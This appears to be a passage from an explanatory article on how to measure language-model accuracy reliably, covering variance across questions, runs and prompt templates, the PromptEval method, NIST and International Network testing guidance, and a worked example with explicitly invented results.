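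Miller recommends comparing two models by giving them the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. In Miller's example, this reduces the variance by a third. Even so, it takes about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With the same method and example values, the smallest difference that 60 questions with ten runs each would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 14 points.

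Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. At temperature zero, a model may always correctly answer a true/false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the variance between runs but increases the variance between questions, which triples in Miller's example, where the success rates were originally spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

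A 2025 talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, described Miller's paper as statistically correct but "very myopic", since established statistical models already handle nearly all of these problems. In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST applied one of these, the generalized linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method estimates the difficulty of each question, splits the variance into its sources, and estimates how accurate a language model would be on similar questions outside the benchmark. A tester who used several prompt templates could add them as another source of variance.

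### Estimating scores under a hundred wordings

Running every question in 100 templates takes 100 times as many model runs as an ordinary test with one template. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptEval, a method that needs fewer runs.

Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. The tester runs only a small share of the cells, chosen at random but so that every row and every column gets about the same number. PromptEval then uses a formula from educational testing. It gives each template *i* a helpfulness $\theta_i$ and each question *j* a difficulty $\beta_j$, and estimates the probability of a right answer as

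$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

With a template of helpfulness 1, the model would have a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. These estimates fill the empty cells, and the average of each row is the estimated score for that template. More elaborate versions also use the text of the templates, so that similar templates get similar estimates.

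Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against complete grids from three benchmarks. Using only as many answers as two to four ordinary tests require, it accurately estimated how scores were spread over 100 or more templates. About 200 answers were enough to estimate the median, but the best and worst scores took more. They suggest using the 95th percentile to represent an expert at writing prompts and the 5th to represent a user who knows nothing about it.

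The formula assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount, so it leaves out *W*. That may be good enough for averages, but it can't show which questions a model gets right in every wording. Someone still has to decide which templates are reasonable.

The researchers also ran 15 downloadable models with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Overall scores changed little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. With 100 templates, a gap of that size implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the 5 points assumed above would be high for this test. But these templates differed mainly in formatting, such as colons and dashes, and changes in wording may affect scores more.

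No template was consistently best across models, so giving every model the same template can accidentally favor one of them. The wording of the grading instructions also affected the results. When GPT-4o-mini compared four models of similar ability using 100 versions of its instructions, the models' ranking changed in 36% of the versions.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for people who test models on automatically scored benchmarks. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

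Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". It asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to tell testers to vary the wording of prompts systematically. In the Princeton researchers' own tests of 14 models, AI agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a server that didn't respond, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently.

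They also gave a good reason for repeating each task. Two models may both succeed 70% of the time, but one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. Users can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first model.

The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends that testers define in advance what they are measuring, calculate how many questions they need, run each question several times, record every change to the prompt and report the uncertainty. It also recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the plan before starting work on the model.

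But the guidance does not require several wordings in the final test. A tester could follow it by refining one prompt on practice questions, then reporting that prompt's score on new questions with an error bar that covers questions and runs. The error bar would leave out all of *T*, the variance between templates. With the values assumed above, that would omit a 5-point error.

NIST also started a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will begin with models that handle images as well as text. Using unseen data makes memorized answers less likely, but a model's answer can still depend on how the question is worded.

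### A worked test: possible or advisable?

Nobody posted a test of the prediction that started the grizzly bear exchange. A test on a current model could have 60 questions. The results below are invented.

The claim is that the model distinguishes what is possible from what is advisable in more than two-thirds of cases, averaged over reasonable wordings. Because the claim is about what the model usually does, the main measure is average accuracy.

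Each test item consists of two questions about the same action, asked in separate chats. One is whether the action is possible in practice, even if it is unwise or illegal. The other is whether the model would advise someone to try it. The model has to answer both correctly.

| Kind of action | Example | Possible? | Advisable? | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible but unwise | Pat a wild grizzly bear | Yes | No | 30 |
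| Possible and sensible | Drink water on a hot day | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Impossible | Jump over a house unaided | No | No | 15 |

A model that always treats the action as possible but unwise gets 30 of the 60 right. A model that can't tell the two halves apart, and so gives the same answer to both, gets at most 30, so neither model can reach two-thirds.

The tester writes 100 actions without trying any of them on a model. Five people answer both halves of the question about each action, and the tester keeps the 88 questions on which at least four people give the intended answers. Li and colleagues used a similar rule for their pairs of everyday decisions. The tester then randomly picks 20 questions for practice and 60 for the test, with the three kinds in the same proportions, and saves the other eight for later.

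The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the questions for practice. Here that would leave only 16 to 24 of the 80 questions for the final test. With the values assumed above, having so few questions would by itself cause an error of about 6 to 7 points, compared with less than 4 points for 60. The Network adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. Since this tester only needs to clear up the instructions, 20 practice questions are enough.

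The prompt lets the model reason at any length but asks for "yes" or "no" on the last line, the only line the scoring program reads. With the first draft of the prompt, 7 of the 40 practice answers end in "it depends". The second draft fixes this by telling the model to choose the better answer. The tester reads all 40 new answers to check the program's scoring.

The tester also writes five templates. One begins "Is it possible in practice to", and another asks whether a person could actually do it, leaving aside whether it is wise or legal. The five people confirm that the templates ask the same thing. After that, the tester changes nothing and runs the 60 questions twice in each template, which makes 600 attempts and, with two halves each, 1,200 answers. The report could look like this:

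| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | Both halves right in more than two-thirds of cases, averaged over reasonable wordings |
| Questions | 100 written, 12 removed as unclear before any model saw them, 20 used for practice, 60 for the test, 8 saved |
| Prompts tried | Two drafts of the instructions, on practice questions only |
| Final test | Five templates, two runs each, no attempts discarded |
| Average accuracy | 474 of 600 attempts (79%), with a 95% interval of about 70 to 88% |
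| Accuracy by template | 85%, 82.5%, 80%, 77.5% and 70% |
| Possible but unwise | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Possible and sensible | 144 of 150 (96%) |
| Impossible | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Right in all ten attempts | 27 of 60 questions (45%) |
| Right in at least one attempt | 58 of 60 questions (97%) |
| No readable answer | 6 of 1,200 answers, scored as wrong |
| Published | All prompts, answers and code, and the 80 questions used |

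The interval uses a standard error of 4.5 points, calculated from the error formula with the values assumed earlier. The whole interval is above two-thirds, so the result supports the claim. It would not support a claim that the model always separates the two, because the model failed at least once on 33 of the 60 questions. The 70% on unwise actions is the most informative figure, since a model that gave the same answer to both halves would have scored zero there.

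A tester who used only one template would have reported 85% with the first or 70% with the last.

To add a second model, the tester would give it the same practice questions and allow the same number of drafts, then compare the two models question by question. With only 60 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

### With one afternoon

Someone with no budget or programming skills can still write 20 questions, ask a friend to answer them, and give each one to the model in three wordings. Each attempt needs a new chat, because earlier answers in a chat become part of the prompt. With the values assumed above, the model's 60 answers give a standard error of about 8 points. That is enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 50%, but not from 90%.

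Someone who wants to understand a single surprising failure can use 40 answers:

- ten runs of the original question,
- ten runs of each of two paraphrases, and
- ten runs of a similar question with the opposite answer.

The first ten results show whether the failure was a fluke, the paraphrases show whether it depends on the wording, and the last ten show whether the model simply favors one answer. All of these results come from one question, so they don't show how the model does on similar questions.

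### Does this cost too much?

For short questions, the computing is cheap. If each of the 1,200 answers in the worked test takes 500 tokens, the total is 600,000 tokens, which would cost $6 at $10 per million. The five people's time would cost more, but they have to check the questions only once, and the tester can then reuse the questions on many models.

The objection is stronger for long tasks. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 runs described earlier cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and few testers could repeat those ten times. But a tester can use ten templates without collecting more answers by dividing the questions among them at random and running each question only once. With the values assumed above, the error is 5.3 points when all 600 questions use one template and 2.3 points when they are divided among ten. The drawback is that this doesn't show which questions the model would get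 right in every wording.

Testers can also reduce grading costs by using extra grading prompts selectively. Subasic and colleagues found that this gave 86% of the improvement in consistency that came from always using five prompts, at about twice the cost of one prompt instead of five times.

The International Network doesn't say which steps a tester with little money should take first. The sensible ones to start with cost almost nothing: stating the claim, choosing the questions before seeing any answers, holding some questions back, and counting every attempt. A tester who can't afford more can make a smaller claim, such as that a model failed one question, in one wording, on all three runs.
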